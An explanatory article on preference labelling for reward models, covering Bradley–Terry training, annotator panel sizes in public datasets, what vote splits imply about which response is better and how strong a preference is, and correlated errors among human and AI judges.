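# Annotator panel size and the meaning of vote splits in preference labelling

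## How a panel's votes become a label for a reward model

Preference labelling means showing people two AI-written responses to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for the kind of response people tend to choose. Often several people judge the same pair, and they sometimes disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators preferred different responses, with at least one annotator having more than a slight preference, in about 39% of pairs in one public dataset and 24% in another.

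Suppose five people judge one pair of responses, and three choose response A while two choose response B. Four people judge another pair and split 2–2. From the 3–2 vote, a reward model could learn that A is better, with no indication of how much, or that A is slightly better. From the 2–2 vote, it could learn that the responses are equally good, or it could learn nothing because the developer dropped the pair before training. What the model learns depends on how the developer turns votes into training data, and how strong the evidence from either vote is depends on how many people voted.

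### What a reward model is for

People find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write the better one, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback. But people are too slow to score every answer a model produces during training. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they had about 65,000 human comparisons, while each of their main training runs needed scores for a million summaries. They trained a reward model to supply those scores. They took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which of two summaries the labelers had preferred. They then trained a separate copy of the summarizer with reinforcement learning, which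 used the reward model's scores to adjust the copy so that it produced higher-scoring summaries.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a reward, r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the reward gap, A's reward minus B's:

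P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that such rewards can therefore only rank responses to the same prompt.

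Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For a single vote, the quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the vote went to A. If the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if A's reward is higher by 2, and to 0.02 if it is higher by 4, so the loss keeps falling after the model has ranked the responses correctly. If A's reward is higher by 2 but the vote went to B, the loss is 2.13. The large loss for confident mistakes limits the gap between the rewards when votes go both ways.

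Now suppose a fraction p of many votes went to A, and write g for the reward gap. The average loss per vote is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

and its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The slope is zero where the predicted probability equals the share of votes, which means at

g = log(p / (1 − p))

With p at 60%, the best gap is 0.41, which gives an average loss of 0.673. A gap of 0 is only slightly worse, at 0.693, but a gap of 2 gives 0.927. A model that scores the more popular response too far above the other can therefore do worse than one that scores them equally. The best gap is 1.39 for an 80% share and 2.94 for a 95% share. When every vote goes to A, there is no best gap because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, and only the limits of the network and the training run stop the gap from growing.

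Bradley–Terry training fits the distance between two responses' rewards as well as which response wins. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this distance as the log odds that a human rater will prefer one response to the other. Distances can be added, whereas a list of winners would give only the order. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model gives A a reward 0.81 higher than C's and predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. In practice, no pair's distance exactly matches its own votes, because one network scores every pair and its parameters are a compromise among them.

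If a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many sampled responses, only the order of the rewards matters, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gap between them matters too. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each reward a penalty for departing from the original summarizer. The penalty was a coefficient β multiplied by the log of the ratio between the summary's probability under the new model and its probability under the original. The best possible model under that objective multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap between A and B. With β at 0.05, as in their main runs, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 3,300, and a gap of zero leaves them unchanged. Real training runs may not reach this optimum, but the calculation gives an idea of how much can depend on whether a close vote becomes a small gap, a large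 one or none.

Some developers do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This method also maximizes the likelihood of the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, as Dubois, Li and colleagues explain in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), so the same questions about labels arise.

### Pool, panel and population

The annotator pool is everyone hired to label a dataset. The panel is the group of n annotators from that pool who judge one particular pair. The pool can be much larger than the panel. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, but each rated responses only in their own conversations, so every panel has one member. Dubois and colleagues had a pool of 16 and obtained four votes on some pairs. A large pool may include a wide range of people, but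 it doesn't add votes to any given pair.

The vote split is the count for each response, such as 3–2. The vote margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's, which is 1 in a 3–2 split and 0 in a 2–2 split. Both describe the panel, which is used to estimate the population share, p, the fraction of all possible annotators who would choose response A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines p as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers A. It distinguishes p from the fraction of n drawn annotators who preferred A, which is the number a dataset contains. A 3–2 split for A gives a vote share of 0.6, which is an estimate of p and, with five votes, can be a poor one.

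The direction of a preference is which response most of the population prefers, which depends on whether p is above or below one half. Its strength is how far p is from one half. Shares of 55% and 95% have the same direction but very different strengths. Strength does not depend on how intensely each person feels. If 95% of people find A very slightly better, the preference is still strong in this sense.

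Some panels in the OpenAI summarization data are large enough to show clearly the difference between a divided vote and a unanimous one. Gooding and Mansoor reproduce two pairs of summaries from these data, each with 22 votes. Annotators split 11–11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US. For a post by someone dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

The meaning of "all possible annotators" depends on an unstated decision about who belongs to the population. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers to agree with the researchers, so their population is something like people who have learned to judge summaries as the researchers do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were instructed to label according to their own opinions rather than an external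 rubric. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own to settle how a system behaves. Disagreement can count as statistical noise when annotators stand in for the designers, but when the aim is to learn what a community prefers, the share of annotators who favour each response is the quantity to be estimated.

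Choosing annotators from a different population can reverse a pair's label. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha considers that figure a lower bound because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are the easier ones. A 2–2 split in MultiPref can therefore mean either that the crowdworkers disagreed with the experts or that each group was divided, and the vote count alone does not distinguish the two.

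### Three ways to turn votes into training data

Majority labelling gives each pair one label, which names the response with more votes and omits the count. The 3–2 pair becomes "A over B", as a 5–0 pair would, and the 2–2 pair has no label until the developer adopts a rule for ties.

Per-vote training treats each annotator's vote as a separate training example. The 3–2 pair becomes five examples, three with A as the chosen response and two with B. The 2–2 pair becomes four examples, two for each response.

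A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1, usually the panel's vote share. The 3–2 pair becomes one example with a target of 0.6, and the 2–2 pair becomes one example with a target of 0.5. In each case, the target replaces p in the average loss above.

Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as standard practice when several annotators have judged a pair.

### Panel sizes in public datasets

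Public datasets differ in how many people judge each pair and which answers they can give. Some scales let an annotator report that the two responses are about equally good, which is a declared tie. A split tie occurs when a panel with an even number of members divides equally, although every member may have had a clear favourite. The table adds one recent dataset to those already mentioned, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains votes on 40,476 pairs from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators.

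| Dataset | Described by | Votes per pair | What each annotator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization data | Stiennon and colleagues | Usually 1, but 22 on some | Confidence that one summary is better, on a nine-point scale; indifference possible |
| AlpacaFarm, cross-annotated set | Dubois and colleagues | 4 | One response is better or slightly better; no tie |
| MultiPref | Jha | 4 (two crowdworkers, two experts) | Five-point preference scale with a tie |
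| HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5, on average 3.41 | A separate five-point helpfulness score for each response |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1 | A slider position for each response, stored as 1 to 100 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5 | Six-step preference scale without a tie, or "neither response is valid" |

Panels are small partly because budgets are limited. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible, and drew only 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared set. HelpSteer2 began with three annotators and added two more where those three disagreed strongly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used larger panels, with at least ten people annotating each of 2,582 prompts in its five-country dataset.

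Answer scales often record more detail than training uses. AlpacaFarm's annotators had to choose a response even when they saw little difference, and about 18% of their preferences were for a "slightly better" response. Dubois and colleagues treated these like any other vote when they trained their models. HelpSteer2's annotators scored responses for helpfulness and were not asked to compare them. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other, so a difference of 1 counts as a slight preference and equal scores give no preference.

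Whether researchers can study vote splits depends mainly on whether the individual votes are public. They are public for the OpenAI data, which is how Gooding and Mansoor could count 11–11 and 22–0 splits, and for PRISM, where each rating carries a pseudonymous participant number. AlpacaFarm's cross-annotations are also public. The *alpaca eval* page, which documents a related evaluation toolkit, lists them as about 2,500 votes from four people on the same 650 examples. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first came out with only aggregated labels, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations for both.

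The original release of HelpSteer2 kept only the three annotations that agreed best and removed about 10% of the samples because the annotators still disagreed too much. Estimates of disagreement based on those files would therefore be too low. Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded annotations, and their version has about 12,000 pairs, compared with about 10,000 in the original.

HelpSteer3-Preference applies a similar filter, then averages the three remaining scores and rounds to the nearest whole number. Annotators score from −3 to 3 and cannot choose zero, but the rounded average can be zero. For example, if two annotators find B slightly better (+1 each) and one finds A slightly better (−1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. The overall preference records this 2–1 vote as a tie, and Wang and colleagues excluded such pairs when training their reward models.

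## What a split says about which response is better

The HelpSteer3-Preference procedure can turn a 2–1 vote into a tie, whereas majority labelling treats it the same as any other win. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how likely it is that the two annotators in the majority picked the better response.

### When every pair is equally difficult

Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it with the same probability, q, above one half. Assume also that A and B are equally likely to be the better response before anyone votes. If "better" means preferred by most of the population, q is the larger of p and 1 − p.

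Five annotators now split 3–2 for A. If A is better, three of them were right and two were wrong, and the probability of this split is 10q³(1 − q)². If B is better, two were right and three were wrong, and the probability is 10q²(1 − q)³. (The 10 counts the possible choices of the three annotators who voted for A.) The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the vote favours A. Here it simplifies to q/(1 − q), because each vote for B cancels one vote for A. The same cancellation works for any split:

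odds that the winner is better = (q / (1 − q))^(vote margin)

At q = 0.7, a single vote gives odds of 2.33 to 1, or a 70% probability, that the chosen response is better. Votes of 2–1 and 3–2 also give 70%, because their margin is 1 too. Votes of 3–0 and 4–1 have a margin of 3 and give 92.7%, and a 5–0 vote gives 98.6%.

The formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) applies it to a jury of 12 that votes 12–0 and a jury of 1,000 that votes 507–493. The larger jury's verdict is slightly more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 rather than 12, even though almost half its members voted against it.

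List also shows that any prior reason to favour one response multiplies the odds that it is better. If A comes from a model whose answers are better 80% of the time, its odds start at 4 to 1. A 3–2 vote for B lowers them to 1.7 to 1, so A still has a 63% probability of being the better response.

Another assumption is that annotators are equally accurate whichever response is better, which could be false if they prefer long answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found that people gave longer responses higher ratings, though longer responses may sometimes deserve them. Suppose annotators pick the better response 80% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. A response that wins 3–2 then has a 47% chance of being better if it is the longer one, and an 87% chance if it is the shorter one.

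### When some pairs are harder than others

No single value of q can describe both the 11–11 and the 22–0 votes that Gooding and Mansoor reproduce from the OpenAI summarization data. Pairs differ in difficulty, so an annotator who is almost always right on one pair may do little better than guess on another.

One way to estimate the probability that most of the population prefers A is to start from a uniform prior on p, the share who prefer A. This prior makes every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After h votes for A and k for B, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^h(1 − p)^k, and the probability that most people prefer A is the fraction of the area under this curve that lies above p = ½. After one vote for A, the curve is a straight line rising from 0 to 1, and three quarters of the area lies above one half. For larger panels, if A wins with h of n votes, the probability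 equals the chance of getting at most h heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a 3–2 vote, that is 42/64, or about 66%.

The table compares this prior with the fixed q of 0.7 and with a prior that favours close pairs. That last prior is the uniform prior updated on a 4–4 vote, and it puts about two thirds of pairs between 35% and 65%.

| Vote split | Every pair has q = 0.7 | Uniform prior on p | Prior favouring close pairs |
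|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 75% | 62% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 69% | 61% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| 4–3 | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

A narrow win in a larger panel is weaker evidence than a single vote because a close split also suggests that the pair is hard to judge. Suppose 90% of people pick the better response on half of all pairs, the easy ones, and only 55% do on the other half, the hard ones. A single vote is then right 72.5% of the time. Hard pairs split 3–2 much more often than easy ones, so they make up 88% of the pairs with that split, and the majority is right on only 59% of 3–2 pairs overall.

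Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) prove the general result for the uniform prior in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They start with a panel in which A leads and add two votes, one for each response. With a fixed q, the added votes cancel. With p unknown, one vote each way has a probability proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If A leads but is the less popular response, p is probably only a little below one half, because A would rarely lead if it were very unpopular. If A is the more popular response, p could be well above one half. The two opposed votes are therefore more likely if A's lead is misleading, so they lower the odds that A is the more popular response. In their example, a unanimous jury of 10 has a 99.95% probability of being right, compared with 88% for a jury of 100 that votes 56–44. The fixed-q formula would give the jury of 100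 the higher probability.

How much a one-vote win weakens as the panel grows depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the probability falls from 75% to 64%, but if p is either 0.7 or 0.3 on every pair, it is 70% for every one-vote win. If most pairs are close, even a single vote is weak evidence, and adding a few almost evenly split votes changes little. A prior with more very lopsided pairs than the uniform one makes the decline steeper. For example, with a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), a single vote gives 82% and a 3–2 vote gives 67%.

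Data on agreement can help a developer choose among these priors. Two annotators drawn at random would agree on 67% of pairs under the uniform prior and 75% under the more lopsided one. Stiennon and colleagues report that their labelers agreed 72% of the time, which suggests a prior somewhere between the two for their summaries. They also show two summaries of a post about wedding planning that split seven labelers 4–3. One covered more of the post but was inaccurate, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. For a 4–3 vote, both priors give the majority roughly a 64% or 65% chance of matching the population's majority.

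### Average accuracy and Condorcet's jury theorem

Larger panels are still right more often on average, even though their one-vote wins are weaker evidence. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers.

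The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. In preference labelling, this can be the response the population prefers, since that is the same whoever is on the panel.

| Panel size | Average accuracy, q = 0.7 | Average accuracy, q = 0.55 | Average accuracy, uniform prior | One-vote win, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 81% | 69% |
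| 5 | 84% | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| 7 | 87% | 61% | 86% | 64% |

When two responses are close in quality, adding annotators improves a panel's accuracy slowly. If each annotator has a probability q = 0.55 of picking the better response, the panel needs about 27 members for its majority vote to be as accurate as one annotator with q = 0.7.

A panel's average accuracy can be a poor guide to any particular pair. At q = 0.7, a panel of five is right 84% of the time overall, but its accuracy depends on the split. About 17% of pairs get a 5–0 vote, which is right 98.6% of the time, and 39% get a 4–1 vote, which is right 92.7% of the time. The remaining 44% split 3–2, and there the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator. Under the uniform prior, each of these splits would occur on a third of pairs, so the frequencies of the splits in a dataset also help show how much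 difficulty varies.

A fourth annotator adds nothing to the average accuracy of a panel of three if a coin toss decides 2–2 votes. The fourth vote can affect the result only if the first three split 2–1 and the fourth annotator sides with the loser. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The first three chose the better response 2–1 and the fourth chose the worse one, with probability 3q²(1 − q) × (1 − q).
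- The first three chose the worse response 2–1 and the fourth chose the better one, with probability 3q(1 − q)² × q.

Both expressions equal 3q²(1 − q)², so a 2–2 vote is equally likely to replace a correct majority or an incorrect one. A coin toss on these pairs is right half the time, just as the original majorities were. At q = 0.7, 26% of pairs end in a 2–2 vote, and accuracy is 78.4% with either three or four annotators. The argument works for any q, so it also holds when pairs differ in difficulty. The fourth vote can still be useful, because a developer can do something other than toss a coin when a pair splits 2–2.

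### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes may still be correlated because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. A confident false claim in a response could mislead most of a panel, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not help. In a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading evidence, accuracy still rises with the number of voters, but only towards a limit, which is the share of cases where the evidence supports the right answer plus half the share where it supports neither answer.

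Whether a shared mistake counts as an error depends on what the label is for. If the label is meant to identify the more accurate response, a false claim that fools every annotator makes the label wrong. If it is meant to record what the population prefers, and the claim would fool the whole population too, the label is correct. Influences that affect only the panel distort the label in both cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could be one such influence, but does not measure the size of the effect. It also points out that if such conditions shift all annotators' judgments in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias, even when the votes are independent.

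Discussion between annotators is a more direct source of correlation. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may well have corrected some mistakes, but unanimity after a discussion is not the same evidence as unanimity among people who judged alone. Their hired labelers also had a chat room for discussing difficult comparisons.

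Correlation makes a panel's vote share less precise. If every two votes have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n votes is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent votes. The effective panel size is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, three votes count as 1.9 independent votes, five as 2.3 and seven as 2.5. The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, no matter how many annotators vote. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of votes needed for a given effective size. At ρ = 0.3, it takes 21 annotators to match three independent ones, and no panel, however large, can match four.

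Correlated mistakes reduce the reliability of unanimous votes the most. Suppose that on 30% of pairs all five annotators follow the same cue, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other pairs they judge independently with q = 0.7. The correlation between any two annotators' mistakes is then 0.3. Compared with a fully independent panel, average accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, but the probability that a 5–0 vote is right falls from 98.6% to 78%. A 3–2 vote is still right 70% of the time, because it can occur only when the annotators judge independently. The panel is slightly more accurate than three independent annotators, although its effective size is only 2.3. The effective size describes the precision of the vote share and cannot simply replace n in the jury theorem.

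Differences in annotators' skill matter less. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) simulated workers whose average accuracy was 75%, and found that the results were about as good when individual accuracy ranged from 51% to 99% as when it was the same for everyone. The paper's predictions failed when each vote had some probability of repeating the previous one. It recommends hiding earlier votes from workers or requiring a larger margin.

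### How correlated are human annotators?

Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate pairs of AI responses to 100 prompts, either as text or as audio. The intraclass correlation coefficient between individual raters was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. These figures cannot serve as ρ in the formula above, because people's ratings also correlate when they independently recognize the same good response. For example, two annotators with q = 0.7 and no shared mistakes would still cast votes that correlate at 0.16. Broukhim and colleagues treat correlation between raters as a sign of reliability, and they report a reliability of 0.74 for the average of about nine text ratings.

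The relevant correlation is between annotators' mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates this for humans on a different task, deciding how two statements relate to each other. Kohli treated the majority of 100 human labels for each item as the correct answer and found that ten human labels had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli drew the labels at random from the overall distribution for each item, so the estimate accounts for mistakes being concentrated on hard items but would miss influences shared by particular annotators.

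Differences in difficulty alone could produce a correlation of this size. The uniform prior on p implies a ρ of 0.11 between mistakes, at which ten votes count as five independent votes. Using that prior to lower confidence in a 3–2 vote already accounts for this correlation, so only influences other than difficulty justify lowering it further.

In their 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The jury theorem would predict a rise to 81% if the researchers were always right and the labelers were independent and equally accurate on every pair.

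The researchers' own errors could explain the shortfall, as could shared mistakes or varying difficulty. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, on a different subset of comparisons. If researchers and labelers all err independently, these agreement rates imply that a researcher is right about 84% of the time and a labeler about 82%. The majority vote of three labelers would then be right 92% of the time but agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. The result is therefore compatible with independent votes but too rough to show that they were independent.

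### Panels of AI judges

Some developers use language models in place of annotators, and the evidence of shared mistakes is much stronger for models. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on the same kind of statements and found correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 between their mistakes, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, five models were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes and all nine to 2.18. The panel was less accurate on that dataset than independent judges would be expected to be, and difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounted for only about 7% of the gap.

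Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known correct answers. The correlation was 0.44 and the effective size 2.0. The majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for independent judges. The best judge is easy to identify only when the correct answers are available. In one of the other datasets, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent.

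Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two companies, and a panel with the best model from each family had an effective size of only 1.9. Repeated answers from one model add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark.

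More capable judges have not removed the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined judges by taking their median score and compared the result with the most accurate single judge on seven sets of ratings. No combination was clearly better on any set, even with higher-tier models. The study also examined confident errors by Jev, a separate decision model. On 82 of the 83 errors for which every higher-tier judge gave a verdict, the median answer of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer.

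## What a split says about how strong the preference is

A developer who knows which response is better still has to decide how far apart the two rewards should be. A 5–0 vote suggests a wider gap than a 3–2 vote, but a panel of five gives only a rough estimate of the share of annotators in general who prefer the response. That share is also only one of three things that people call the strength of a preference.

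### Share, intensity and reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between A and B depends only on the share of the population that prefers A. Neither the gap nor the share shows whether an individual annotator finds A slightly better or far better.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses on which almost everyone makes the same choice. In one pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling error; in the other, one response contains dangerously wrong medical advice. Because both shares are close to 100%, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. They also describe a model that gains 100 units of value by fixing a medical error on one prompt, and a rival that is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, although the first model is far more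 valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer would most prefer from data that show only which response won each comparison.

The share of annotators who prefer a response and the strength of their preferences can point to different responses. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better. The share favours A, with a reward gap of 0.41. But if "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, the total is 3 for A and 6 for B. Strong opposing preferences are fairly common. Zhang and colleagues found that on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

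The reward gap implied by a split also depends on how variable people's choices are. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model each response's value to an annotator as its reward plus random noise, whose scale can differ between prompts. The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2. Votes alone therefore can't separate the reward gap from the noise scale, no matter how many people vote.

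### Converting a split into a gap

If k of n annotators choose A, the vote share k/n can stand in for p in the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap:

g = log(k / (n − k))

A 2–1 vote gives a gap of 0.69, a 3–2 vote 0.41 and a 4–3 vote 0.29, although all three have a vote margin of 1. A large panel can give strong evidence of which response most people prefer even when the preference is weak. Under the uniform prior, a vote of 5,100 to 4,900 makes it about 98% likely that most people prefer A, but the gap is only 0.04.

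The formula fails for unanimous votes. It gives an infinite gap for 3–0 and 5–0, and even for the single vote that most pairs in most datasets receive. A common repair is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which replaces the vote share with

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under the uniform prior, this is both the average value of p after the vote and the probability that the next annotator will choose A.

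| Vote split | Gap from the vote share | Smoothed share | Gap from the smoothed share | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.90 |
| 3–2 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| 2–1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 4–1 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 3–0 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 5–0 | infinite | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.48 to 1 |
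| 7–0 | infinite | 0.89 | 2.08 | 0.59 to 1 |

The smoothed gap for a unanimous vote depends heavily on the prior. A 5–0 vote gives a gap of 1.79 with the uniform prior, 0.69 with the prior that favours close pairs (the uniform prior updated on a 4–4 vote), and 2.40 with the prior that gives more weight to lopsided pairs (proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p))). The gap for a 3–2 vote varies much less, from 0.13 to 0.34.

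Smoothing also limits the size of the gap. With five votes, the smoothed gap cannot exceed 1.79, which corresponds to a share of 86%. If 95% of the population prefers A, the correct gap is 2.94, but the smoothed share from a panel of five will average only 82%.

### How little a small panel shows

The intervals in the table come from the exact method for binomial counts. It excludes a value of p if, at that value, the probability of a vote for A at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, is below 2.5%. After a 3–2 vote for A, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so A's reward could be anywhere from 1.76 below B's to 2.89 above it.

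With small panels, the exact method's intervals are wider than necessary and contain the true value more than 95% of the time. The uniform prior gives a narrower interval for a 3–2 vote, from 0.22 to 0.88, which still includes large majorities for either response. Both calculations assume that annotators vote independently, so the uncertainty would be larger if they shared mistakes.

A 5–0 vote does not quite rule out an evenly divided population, because its exact interval starts at 0.48. The 22-vote panels that Gooding and Mansoor reproduce are much more informative. The 11–11 vote puts p between 0.28 and 0.72, and the 22–0 vote puts it above 0.84. Estimating a share near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 votes.

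A small panel can be unanimous even when the population it is drawn from is evenly divided. This happens 25% of the time with a panel of three, 6% with a panel of five and just under 2% with a panel of seven. In a dataset of 10,000 evenly divided pairs with three votes each, about 2,500 would look like clear wins.

Strong preferences can produce close votes too. If 80% of the population prefers A, a panel of five splits 3–2 for A about 20% of the time and 3–2 for B another 5%. A 4–1 vote in either direction is little better for distinguishing this population from an evenly divided one, since it occurs 42% of the time in the first and 31% in the second.

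### What repeated votes reveal about a whole dataset

A dataset with thousands of pairs can show how common strong preferences are, even if no panel is large enough to show which pairs have them. How much it can show depends on the number of votes per pair.

Suppose A always comes from a new model and B from an old one. In one dataset, on every pair, 70% of people prefer A. In another, everyone prefers A on 70% of pairs and everyone prefers B on the rest. With one vote per pair, A wins 70% of the votes in both datasets, and collecting more pairs will never distinguish them. Two votes per pair will, because annotators agree on 58% of pairs in the first (0.7² + 0.3²) and on all of them in the second.

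The general rule uses the moments of the distribution of p. The first moment is the average of p across pairs, the second is the average of p², and so on. The average of p² is also the probability that two annotators both choose A on a pair drawn at random. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that n votes per pair allow estimates of the first n moments but contain no information about higher ones. To estimate the second moment, they take all combinations of two votes on the same pair, find the fraction in which both went to A, and average that fraction over the pairs.

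In many preference datasets, A and B are only positions on a screen. If the developer assigns them at random, the average share is 50% by design and single votes reveal nothing about strength. Two votes per pair then reveal the variance of p, because

rate of agreement between two annotators = ½ + 2 × variance of p

Stiennon and colleagues report 72% agreement among their labelers, which would imply a variance of 0.11. That variance could arise if opinion divided 83–17 on every pair, or if labelers were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 56%.

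A third vote does not separate these possibilities, since three annotators would all agree on 58% of pairs in either case. Random positions make the distribution of p symmetric around one half, so its third moment follows from the first two. A fourth vote helps because panels of four would split 2–2 on 12% of pairs if every pair had an 83–17 division, and on 21% in the mixed dataset. A fifth vote improves the estimate for its own pair but, because of the same symmetry, identifies nothing new about the distribution.

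These estimates could replace the uniform prior in smoothing. Tian and colleagues imagine flipping many coins twice each and getting each of the four possible results (HH, HT, TH and TT) about a quarter of the time. Nearly every coin must then be close to fair, so even a coin that landed heads twice is probably close to fair. Similarly, a 2–0 vote is weak evidence of a strong preference in a dataset where annotators agree only half the time.

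If p has a symmetric beta distribution, like the three priors above, the right number of imaginary votes at 72% agreement is 0.64 per side instead of 1. This raises the gap from 1.79 to 2.18 for a 5–0 vote and from 0.29 to 0.32 for a 3–2 vote.

Estimating the distribution without assuming its shape is harder. Tian and colleagues measure the error as the average distance the estimated values of p would have to move to match the true ones. With enough items, their method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the error of a plain histogram of vote shares shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the observed votes most probable achieves the same rate as Tian and colleagues' method.

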